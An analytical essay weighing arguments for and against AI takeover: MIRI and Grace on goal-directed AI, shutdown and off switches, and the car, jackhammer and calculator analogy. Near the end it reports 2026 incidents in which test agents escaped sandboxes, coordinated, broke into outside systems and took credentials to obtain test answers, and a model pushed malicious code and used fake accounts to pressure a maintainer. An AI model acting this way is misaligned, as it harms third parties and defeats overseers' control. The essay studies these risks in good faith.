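MIRI argues that long projects in a surprising world require goal-oriented behaviour, so an AI that can complete them will behave this way. By goal-oriented behaviour it means only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term result. The chess program Stockfish plans around every obstacle and never goes easy on an opponent, yet it has no feelings about winning. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Scientific American, objected in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." His objection counts against the claim that intelligence brings a wish to rule, but MIRI's argument does not depend on that claim.

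Grace doubts that AI systems must be that persistent. She describes a range of systems, from an ordinary thermostat to one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68°F. A household robot built from an enormous number of if-then reflexes could tidy reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. Buyers might prefer such a robot, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. Her suggestion is most convincing for routine work, since it is harder to see how reflexes could handle a project whose obstacles nobody foresaw. According to MIRI, the leading AI companies are also trying to build goal-oriented systems.

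Engineers write a learning procedure that builds the AI's neural network, so nobody chooses the network's aims directly, and they may be the wrong ones. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them tastes for sugar and fat that only roughly served that end. Once people could invent junk food, they could satisfy those tastes in ways that didn't serve it. Grace answers that an AI's values need not be perfect. People's own values differ, so a range of values is acceptable, and an AI that learned from many examples might end up within that range.

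She also disputes Yudkowsky's older argument that human value is fragile. He had suggested that a future designed without the human dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace says that human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose looks wrong, yet AI systems that learn from photographs do not leave out noses. Her point is a good reply to the fear that programmers will omit something when they write down human values by hand. But a face generator shows only that AI can learn what faces look like, and the takeover argument is about what an AI pursues. MIRI notes that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. Grace allows that if training produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share its trainers' goal, its real aims "could be just about anything."

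An AI can have a reason to resist human control even if it has no survival instinct. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is a person who tries to switch the AI off or give it a different goal, because either would leave the ball at the bottom.

Grace finds two gaps in this argument. First, an AI might care only about the near future. A chess player who wants only to win the current timed game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources for better chess later. Second, a takeover might be too difficult to be worth attempting. Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but it is so difficult that she never considers it. For an AI, a takeover would have to become easy enough to go from a laughable plan to the best one available. How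 often an AI's aims lead to conflict therefore depends partly on how easily it could win.

Grace also tests the argument as a whole by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and do things no individual could. They cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who can control them, and that they are not very smart or coherent. Grace answers that the argument then has to include those differences. MIRI's version includes them because it concerns software that far surpasses human ability, but its conclusion then depends on that large gap and not just on powerful systems having their own goals.

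Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. But MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. To reach 90%, the steps would need to average about 98% each. MIRI can partly avoid this multiplication because it treats long-range competence, persistence and resistance to interference as nearly the same thing.

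Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled. Two correspond to steps in the argument: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, and whether an AI with the wrong aims would win. The third is what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system, which the five steps don't address. Years of experience with weaker AI might teach people how to contain superhuman AI, or might leave them unable to do without AI.

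### Whether people can cut the power

The objection in *AI and the doomsday scenario* that people could simply shut the machines down concerns the last step, the AI's means to win. *Can't we just unplug it?* replies with six properties that make a system hard to shut down. The essay grew out of a meeting at the British foreign ministry where officials asked that question. A system may gain power too fast for people to react, as a flash flood does, or too quietly for them to notice. It may have no single point of failure, people may depend on it, and it may defend itself or deter attack. It may also copy itself or spread, as computer viruses and invasive weeds do. The essay argues that any one of these properties, if strong enough, can prevent a shutdown.

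Engineers already build in some of these properties for commercial reasons. Good software design avoids single points of failure, and engineers plan for someone pulling out a power cable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI has no single off switch. Companies could turn off individual servers, but very capable systems run across many computers. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and shut down the resources they need. As of September 2026, researchers did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

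Governments would also need to know where AI hardware is before they could inspect it or shut it down, as Barnett (2025) points out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be drastic. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools used against the rogue system. The first two would do enormous damage to everyone who relies on electronics or the internet.

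The cost of shutting down an AI makes it hard to say who "we" are when people say that we can unplug it. Those who stood to lose from the shutdown would have a reason to oppose it, much as a large bank is too big to fail because its failure would hurt too many others. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that this sort of dependence will cause trouble soonest, and that emotional attachment to AI companions will matter perhaps as much as money. MIRI similarly warns that AI will become steadily more costly to shut down as the economy comes to rely on it.

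Yet MIRI also wants an off switch and considers building one the world's top immediate priority. Its off switch would require governments to track the hardware, restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who gives the shutdown order and how people carry it out. The two sides agree that people can cut the power to AI, but disagree about whether they will still be able to in an emergency if nobody prepares for one.

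A related objection is that the machines need people to keep them running. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, observed that few if any robots had the dexterity to repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers. An AI that wiped out humanity under those conditions would soon lose electricity. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI able to plan ahead would suddenly exterminate people. The objection holds only while robots lack that dexterity, which is why one of Lee's readers proposed banning robots that could do such work. The need for human maintenance also gives people less protection from an AI that tried to rule them than from one that tried to kill them, since an AI that ruled people could make them do the maintenance.

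### Whether intelligence is enough to win power

*Superintelligence FAQ* claims that humans control lions completely, although intelligence is their only advantage over them. Lee objects that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. One reader of the newsletter supported Lee's objection with the example of the European conquest of the Americas. The Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had cannons and muskets and carried diseases. If they had arrived without modern tools, they would have needed decades to make a gun from scratch.

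The history supports the objection only in part. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, far too few to conquer the Aztec Empire even with better weapons. Most of his fighters came from local peoples who resented Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans, and smallpox weakened the defenders. Disease explains much less in the Indian Ocean, where the Portuguese under Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 from people who already had gunpowder and the same Old World illnesses. These conquerors needed both weapons and manpower, but they could get some of the manpower through diplomacy.

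Grace makes the objection more general, arguing that an AI somewhat smarter than one person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. Within modern society, intelligence brings only modest advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help.

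This is a strong argument against a takeover by a lone machine slightly above the human level, but a much weaker one against a takeover by a very large number of machines that share what they learn. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people both at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. *Superintelligence FAQ* likewise concedes that a single human dropped among lions with no materials would die, but answers that an AI would arrive in the middle of human civilisation, with people to persuade and computer networks to exploit. It points out that the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin turned a post on an internet forum into a fortune worth billions.

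MIRI agrees that weapons win wars. It pictures a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. It expects such a nation to beat humanity for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly thinking can produce new technology.

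Lee thinks the physical world would slow an AI down a great deal. In a discussion with readers, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers trying to build an army. It would need permits for large factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would notice what they were making. Building on a remote island would require ports and airports first, and somebody would spot the deliveries. Another exchange in Understanding AI concerned rockets. A million fast AIs could design one far sooner than human engineers could, but somebody would still have to build and test it, because every simulation simplifies and only a physical test shows whether it left out something important. A reader replied that people put up new kinds of skyscraper without watching prototypes collapse. MIRI accepts that tests take time and compares a superintelligence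 to the designers of space probes, who plan and simulate heavily because they get few trials. It also expects an AI to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments.

An AI that is good at other things might still be bad at conquest. *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, points out that the chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, and expects AI to be especially flawed at jobs nobody built it for, such as taking over the planet. One answer is that developers have ordinary reasons to train AI in strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations, and a takeover would require much the same skills.

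An AI might not need an army if people already followed its instructions. One of Lee's readers pointed out that warehouse staff pack whatever the system assigns and that millions of drivers follow the route on their phones. Another participant could not see how traffic jams would lead to ruling the world. Lee proposes that people keep control of the physical world and, above all, not put AI in charge of weapons and key infrastructure. Control of those would give an AI an advantage beyond its intelligence.

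## The argument from cars, jackhammers and calculators

Many sceptics reject the takeover argument without going through its steps. They point out that people have lived for generations among machines that outdo them. Cars outrun people, jackhammers hit harder and calculators do sums faster, yet none of these machines rules anybody. They conclude that a machine that outthinks people need not rule them either.

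This set of three examples has no known author. Different writers have used them, usually one or two at a time. Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer, came close to using all three in Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians*, where he listed number-crunching computers alongside cars and bicycles and wrote that AI "is and will remain a tool." Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* similarly presents cars, aeroplanes and computers as extensions of human powers.

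### Speed, force and reckoning

The car is the argument's example of speed. Futurism quotes Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer, as saying in 2023 that a car can go faster than a human runner, "and yet we don't say that the car has become a better runner." David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, gave a reason for this in an interview with Leslie (2023) in *FLASHPOINTS #12*. A car is faster only on an even surface, and a flight of stairs will stop a Formula One car.

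Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, points out in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026) that car accidents kill more than a million people a year. The comparison with cars is therefore about control rather than harm. A machine can kill people on an enormous scale and change where they live and work without controlling anyone.

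*Mathocalypse* (Stewartson, 2026) calls AI "a kind of digital jackhammer for mining patterns in math." A jackhammer multiplies force, while its operator decides where to use it. The essay appeared in November 2026, shortly after AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to Stewartson, the AI searched through a huge number of combinations of known steps until one sequence worked, and the mathematical ideas it combined all came from humans.

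This picture leaves out the hardest part of the search, which is telling promising steps from hopeless ones. A proof of only forty steps, with twenty choices at each, would already allow about 10<sup>52</sup> sequences, as many as the grandmaster's forty moves, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. No computer can try that many sequences, so a program that finds such a proof has to be very good at choosing which steps to try. A jackhammer makes no such choices, because its operator decides where to strike. Stewartson's claim that mathematics suits machines unusually well is stronger, because a proof-checking program can test each attempt without a human. Computers can also test software and score games, but nobody has an automatic check for good diplomacy.

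In this argument, the calculator represents one kind of thinking. "Your calculator is a genius in math," Kevin Kelly wrote in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), and nobody fears it. Stewartson won't call it smart, since it only runs a specific program faster than a person can. Krakauer told Leslie that no one considers a calculator better at maths than the great mathematician Henri Poincaré, although it multiplies faster than he did. Schreiber writes in *Math in the Age of AI* that pocket calculators made skill at mental arithmetic obsolete, and that people do not feel this as a loss.

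The calculator is the hardest of the three examples for someone who expects an AI takeover to dismiss. Cars and jackhammers are easy to dismiss because humans didn't come to dominate the planet through speed or strength, and horses have more of both. But arithmetic is a form of thinking, and people once did it for a living. Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* traces the job title "computer" to the 1600s and describes NASA's reliance on human computers such as Katherine Johnson for its early space missions. A smart watch can now add billions of times faster than any of them could.

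Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, praises the philosopher Thomas Hobbes for the formula "Reasoning is but reckoning", which means that a physical process of calculation can produce rational thought. People who expect superintelligent computers have to believe something similar, or they would have no reason to think that silicon could reason. But calculators already reckon better than any person, and this has given them no power. People who expect superintelligence therefore have to explain what else a machine needs before its thinking becomes dangerous.

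They can answer that a calculator has a few fixed operations and never chooses which sum to do. As Pinker notes, Turing argued that simple machines can carry out any computation. The same elementary steps that add up a shopping bill can, in a different program, plan a route or play chess. A calculator is harmless because it does few things and has no aims, not because calculation is harmless. This is a good answer, but whoever gives it must admit that superhuman performance at a mental task is not by itself a sign of danger. Such performance is also a poor guide to what machines will master next. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* observes that certain "high" intellectual functions proved far easier to simulate with simple machines than most people had imagined.

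### Four arguments in one comparison

The comparison combines at least four arguments. Each has its own premises, so a critic can refute one without refuting the others.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Induction from past machines | Many machines have outdone people at something. None has taken control of people. AI is another such machine. | AI will probably not take control either. |
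| One skill is not general power | Taking control of the world requires many skills. A machine that excels at one skill may lack all the others. AI's successes are of this narrow kind. | AI's successes do not show that it could take control. |
| Intelligence has no single scale | To overtake people in general, machines would have to pass them on a common scale. Intelligence is a collection of different abilities with no common scale. | Machines cannot become "smarter than humans" in any sense that would lead to a takeover. |
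| Machines have no wants | Nothing seizes power unless it wants something. Ability does not create wants, and machines have none. | A machine will not seize power, however able it is. |

### Reasoning from past machines

Fortune (2015) states the induction most plainly in its summary of experts who saw no threat from robots: "the coming years will look like all the ones that came before". Krakauer told Leslie that he was interested only in arguments with strong precedent. He wanted people to compare AI with firearms, land mines and nuclear weapons, and judged that in 2023 it was about as dangerous as junk mail. Stewartson sees a "vanishingly small difference" between Stone Age tools and the largest data centres.

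Kaplan applies the same reasoning to software that writes software, which many people regard as the start of a runaway process. The first programmers wrote long lists of elementary machine commands. When languages such as Fortran let them write code closer to ordinary algebra, experienced programmers dismissed it as "not real programming." Each later language hid more of the machine's workings, until people could instruct a chatbot in plain English. Kaplan sees a computer that programs itself as the end point of this development, in which people still say what the program should do.

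The long record of earlier machines should count for something, but none of them had autonomy, the property that worries people about AI. We can therefore learn very little from them about machines that do. Krakauer partly concedes this. He says the new ingredient people are adding is autonomy, as if a nuclear weapon had a mind of its own, but he considered that a very strong claim about programs that predict the next word in a sentence. His precedents apply only as long as AI lacks autonomy.

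Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, draws the opposite lesson from experience, saying he knows of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. Both arguments fit the same history, but they differ on whether AI belongs with machines, which people have always controlled, or with intelligent beings, among which the more intelligent species has usually dominated. *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives an exception to Hinton's rule, since the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. But a boss and a brilliant employee are far closer in ability than a human and a horse.

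Horses are the best precedent that any sceptic offers. Brooks (2017), a roboticist, points out that people lived with horses and used them for thousands of years without anyone proving a theorem about how they would behave, although horses have superhuman strength and desires of their own. Horses are a better comparison than cars because a horse can want something different from its rider. Yet people managed horses by outthinking them, so the example fits Hinton's rule just as well.

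In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) argues that events have weakened the induction. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying once AI agents were breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI was solving major mathematical problems. By September 2026 he thought that these things had happened, and he had lost patience with people who responded by naming some new feat as the real test. These warning signs don't amount to a takeover, but they do count against the premise that AI is a machine like any other, because cars and calculators have never broken out of containment.

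### One skill and many

Brooks argues that people wrongly infer from a machine's success at one task that it can do related ones. They reasonably make this inference about other people, as when a visitor to a foreign city assumes that a stranger who gives clear directions can also explain how to pay for the bus. In 2017 a program could correctly label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park", but it could not determine whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old baby can throw one. MIT Technology Review made the same point about programs that win at Go, which could not identify the game they were playing as Go rather than golf. Pinker called each such system "an idiot savant" in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018).

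These examples are out of date, since the chatbots of 2026 can answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees and explain the rules of both Go and golf. But the warning against judging a machine's overall ability from its best performance still holds. Shane Legg accepts it in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He said that AI systems spoke perhaps 150 languages but were poor at learning a new job over time and could misjudge which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away. He expected such gaps to close within a few years.

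Kelly's version of the argument does not depend on what AI could do in any particular year. Machines as a class can beat a human at running, lifting and precise cutting, but after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything. He expects that many artificial minds will likewise exceed people in some respect, but that none will do so in every respect.

Kelly is right that each physical machine does only one thing, but this is limited evidence against an AI takeover. A takeover would require only the skills that yield power, and an AI that misjudges the size of parked cars might have those. An AI also doesn't need every skill itself if it can operate other machines, just as people travel faster than horses by driving cars. An AI that can use a calculator, steer a vehicle and run a factory's software can draw on the abilities of all these machines. Their specialization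 protects people only as long as people are the ones who combine them.

### Intelligence without a ladder

Kelly's main objection is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. People picture it as a ladder, with mice on a low rung, geniuses near the top and AI about to climb past them. He challenges the reader to rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. Nobody can, because biologists measure different kinds of animal thinking separately and have no measure that covers them all. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways.

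Kelly concludes from this that human intelligence is a peculiar mixture that evolved to keep one species alive, rather than a general intelligence, and that it occupies one corner of the space of possible minds. In his view, AI systems will occupy other corners, especially as they run on silicon rather than living tissue. He also argues that no mind can be best at everything, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many things but none of them very well. He therefore expects hundreds of new kinds of thinking that are different from human thought rather than above it.

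Kaplan agrees that intelligence is not a measurable quantity and compares it to beauty or virtue. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who in 1983 proposed separate linguistic, musical, spatial and other intelligences. Kaplan also warns against treating test scores as a common scale. An AI that passes the bar exam may be unable to practise law, because the exam largely tests recall and a lawyer's daily work is different. In *AGI*, Koetsier interviews Neil Lawrence, who for similar reasons calls the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, "kind of nonsense". Lawrence recalls the saying attributed to Henry Ford that customers would have asked for a faster horse. He suggests that people who ask AI for a more intelligent human are making the same mistake.

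The critics are right that no single number captures intelligence, but one competitor can be better than another without one. Sports fans may never agree on how much a good long jump is worth against a good sprint, yet they know that an Olympic decathlete is a better athlete than a toddler, because the decathlete wins every event. Machines could overtake people in the same way, by becoming better at one ability after another.

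AI systems might not have to beat humans at every task to take over. Kelly's squirrel remembers acorns far better than humans do, but humans still decide whether its wood becomes a car park. Being best at something does not protect a species if other abilities determine who gets their way. A reader of Persuasion replied to Kaplan more bluntly, asking why the definition of intelligence mattered when the systems were plainly getting better at programming, mathematics and much else.

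Kelly's point about trade-offs is stronger, but it assumes that resources are fixed. A Swiss Army knife performs poorly because all its blades have to fit in a pocket, whereas a workshop can hold a good saw and a good screwdriver. Brains are similarly limited by the size of the skull, but data centres can be much larger.

Kelly admits that he could be wrong, since people know so little about what intelligence is, and says the chance of some kind of AI singularity is above zero. He compares it to an asteroid strike, a risk that he thinks deserves some preparation but should not dominate policy. He also agrees with the people he criticises that engineers should work out how to give AI values that match human ones.

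### Machines without wants

Pinker argues in Popular Science that people who believe in an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He compares jet planes, which fly better than eagles, but which no one expects to swoop down and seize cattle. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans both reason and want to dominate rivals because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive. A designed mind might have no desire to dominate. It could resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, clever creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

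In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun likewise argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or claws, and doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone explains dominance better than intelligence does. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fortune (2023), says that AI is "not going to come alive any more than your toaster will." In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he adds that people own and control AI like any other technology. Kaplan believes that a superintelligent computer, if anyone managed to build one, would just wait for input.

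This argument is a convincing reply to films in which a computer becomes conscious and comes to hate people. It is much less convincing against MIRI's version of the takeover argument, which requires only that a machine have an objective people could interfere with, and people routinely give machines objectives. Kaplan himself says that the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 was carrying out an assigned task. If so, the task was enough to lead to the breakout without the model having to want anything.

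Kaplan also replies that a program which departs from its user's intentions has a "bug" and has not acquired goals of its own. This distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but less to the people affected. A sufficiently capable program that persistently pursues the wrong objective could do the same things whether we call its objective a bug or a desire.

Pinker and Brooks both argue that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. Pinker writes that a robot told to "Grab the waiter" would lift the head waiter over its head only in a television comedy. Brooks finds it absurd that a program could work out how to subvert human society without noticing that it was causing problems for humans.

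They are probably right that an intelligent machine would understand what people mean, and today's chatbots seldom take an idiom literally. But Pinker's own distinction between thinking and wanting weakens the rest of the argument. If intelligence does not supply goals, then a machine can know exactly what its makers intended and still pursue something else, just as a con artist understands a victim's wishes without sharing them. Sceptics who use the distinction to show that a clever machine need not want power cannot also assume that it will want what people want.

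One reader of Kaplan's essay, who agreed with most of it, worried about AI that never acquires a will. An army, police force or border agency could build it into surveillance or targeting, and engineers, officials and operators could each pass the responsibility to someone else. That would be a catastrophe but not an AI takeover, because people would still run the institution.

### The same machines as evidence that humans are no ceiling

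Some people who expect superintelligence use almost the same examples. Legg told the Google DeepMind podcast that humans cannot outrun a dragster over 100 metres, lift more than a crane or see further than the Hubble telescope, and that he expects machines to surpass humans in cognition too. AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, says that skyscrapers are larger than people, bulldozers stronger, aeroplanes faster and bridges sturdier, and argues that machines can eventually become much better than people at general problem-solving too.

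Legg supports the comparison with figures for the human brain and for a data centre of the kind that engineers could build.

| | Human brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

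These are advantages in resources, which do not produce intelligence by themselves. A data centre that processes payrolls has all of them and understands nothing. Legg therefore makes his forecast conditional on people's growing understanding of how to build intelligent systems. He also allows that some problems may be so hard to compute that a superintelligence would do little better at them than a person. Kelly asks what evidence anyone has that humans are not already at the maximum, and the figures do provide some. AISafety.info answers differently, arguing that evolution cannot plan ahead and that humans are merely its first generally intelligent design that worked, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were also close to the best possible one.

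The dragster and the crane support the idea of a mind that thinks human thoughts at enormous speed, but they give little reason to expect thoughts that no human could follow. A crane lifts as a person does, but it can lift more. Aeroplanes are a better example of a difference in kind. Kelly points out that a propeller on a fixed wing was a way of flying unknown in nature, and he expects engineers to invent equally alien ways of thinking.

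Both sides can use the same list of machines because every machine on it surpasses people at something and is controlled by people. Legg and AISafety.info use the first fact to argue that AI can surpass people at thinking, while sceptics use the second to argue that people would still be in control if it did. These conclusions are compatible: Zador and LeCun can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war and still expect humans to command them. Legg's comparison supports only the first step of the takeover argument, that AI comes to exceed humans at the skills that yield power, and gives no reason to think that AI would use those skills against anyone.

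Legg's main disagreement is with those who deny that intelligence has a scale. If "smarter than humans" means nothing, then no machine can outthink people in general the way a dragster outruns them. But sceptics who take this view cannot also reply that a machine which outthinks people would be as harmless as a car which outruns them.

Both uses of the list also treat thinking as one more skill, like lifting or running. If that assumption is wrong, the sceptics' argument suffers more. The purpose of thinking does not affect whether machines can surpass people at it, but it does affect whether people keep control, because people control everything else by thinking. A crane is far stronger than its operator but stays under control because the operator decides what it lifts, and no crane has made that decision itself.

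## Whether the comparison holds for AI agents

Unlike a crane, whose operator makes every decision, an AI agent makes some decisions itself. So whether the comparison with cars, jackhammers and calculators still holds depends on which features kept those machines under control. The table compares these machines with a 2026 AI agent on five properties.

| | Car | Jackhammer | Calculator | AI agent (2026) |
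|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of skill | Carries people and goods | Breaks hard surfaces | Does arithmetic | Writes software, proves theorems, runs experiments and much else, with uneven success |
| Need for an operator | A driver, or a passenger who names a destination | Someone to hold and aim it | Someone to press each key | Someone to set the task; the agent chooses most of the steps |
| Pursuit of an aim over many steps | None, unless it drives itself | None | None | Yes, for hours or days |
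| Help in building its successor | None | None | Does sums for the designers | Writes code, runs experiments and watches over training |
| Ease of copying | A factory builds each one | A factory builds each one | A factory builds each one, though an app copies instantly | Copies as a file, but needs costly chips to run |

### Breadth of skill

The argument that one skill is not general power was strongest when each AI system did only one thing. A single model now does many kinds of work, so a sceptic can no longer assume that a model that succeeds in one field is incompetent in all the others.

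The gaps in agents' abilities are still large, even within one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's researchers' tasks without human help. From August to mid-October, the estimated success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users to 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Breadth therefore weakens the one-skill argument but doesn't refute it, because an agent that fails three-quarters of the time at an ordinary engineering job probably lacks some of the abilities a takeover would require.

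These figures fit Kelly and Kaplan's view that intelligence has no single scale, since an average of 79% and 25% would describe neither job. None of the five comparisons contradicts this view. But an agent could have every property in the last column without being "smarter than humans" on any common scale, so the view does not imply that agents are safe.

### The operator

A jackhammer stops when the worker lets go of the trigger, and a calculator does nothing until someone presses a key. The operators of these machines decide what to use them for and also control each step. In a driverless car, the passenger still chooses the destination, but the car does the steering. Kaplan writes in Persuasion that he can ask his Tesla to take him to the grocery store and it will drive to his usual Safeway.

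Agents divide the work in much the same way. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI reported that agents finished 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers had learned which tasks agents do well, the percentages would rise even without any improvement in the agents.

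Other figures show how much people still do. When OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that agents rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI itself says that humans are "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). The two companies counted different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

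All this weakens the induction from past machines, because hardly any of them chose their own steps. People are still involved in most of the work, as a sceptic can fairly point out, but an agent that needs a person's help to succeed may still be able to act without a person's permission. On the 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not finish unaided, they still ran commands and changed files, and the percentages do not measure what they did along the way.

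### Two incidents in July 2026

Two tests that went wrong provide the best evidence on what agents do to achieve a goal. In the first, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant most of the agents to work alone, on isolated virtual computers without internet access. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

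OpenAI puts much of the blame on tasks that the agents could neither solve nor give up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up about a fifth of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents began to divide the work among themselves, and some called themselves a "swarm". Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

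The agents behaved differently from one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation. Other agents refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". A few took destructive steps to stop the group from moving private data.

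People regained control slowly. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour during training in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not learn of its significance. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and an investigation began only on 19 July, after a security alert. Staff then stopped the test runs and quarantined the model. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", in which agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed."

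OpenAI had deliberately run the test with reduced safeguards, which affects how far the result applies elsewhere. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. The number of break-outs that remain depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If an unprotected agent broke out once in ten runs and a protected one once in a thousand, a million protected runs would still produce about a thousand break-outs. July was not the only occasion, according to the state of California, which sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

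The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, ran the other test. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic, in its own assessment that month, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

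The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, but the model did not attack less often. Yet when researchers separately asked it about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Pinker and Brooks expected a machine clever enough to do serious damage to understand that people would object, but this model attacked even though it apparently understood this.

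### Kaplan's reading and the alternative

Kaplan wrote about the Hugging Face incident the day after it made the news. He pointed out that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards and told its program to pursue advanced attacks, which it did. Although the program had the whole internet open to it, it "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results" rather than starting a project of its own. Kaplan concluded that AI has no goals except the ones people give it. Because "there is no 'them,'" he argued, anyone who told an AI to wipe out humanity would be at fault if it somehow succeeded.

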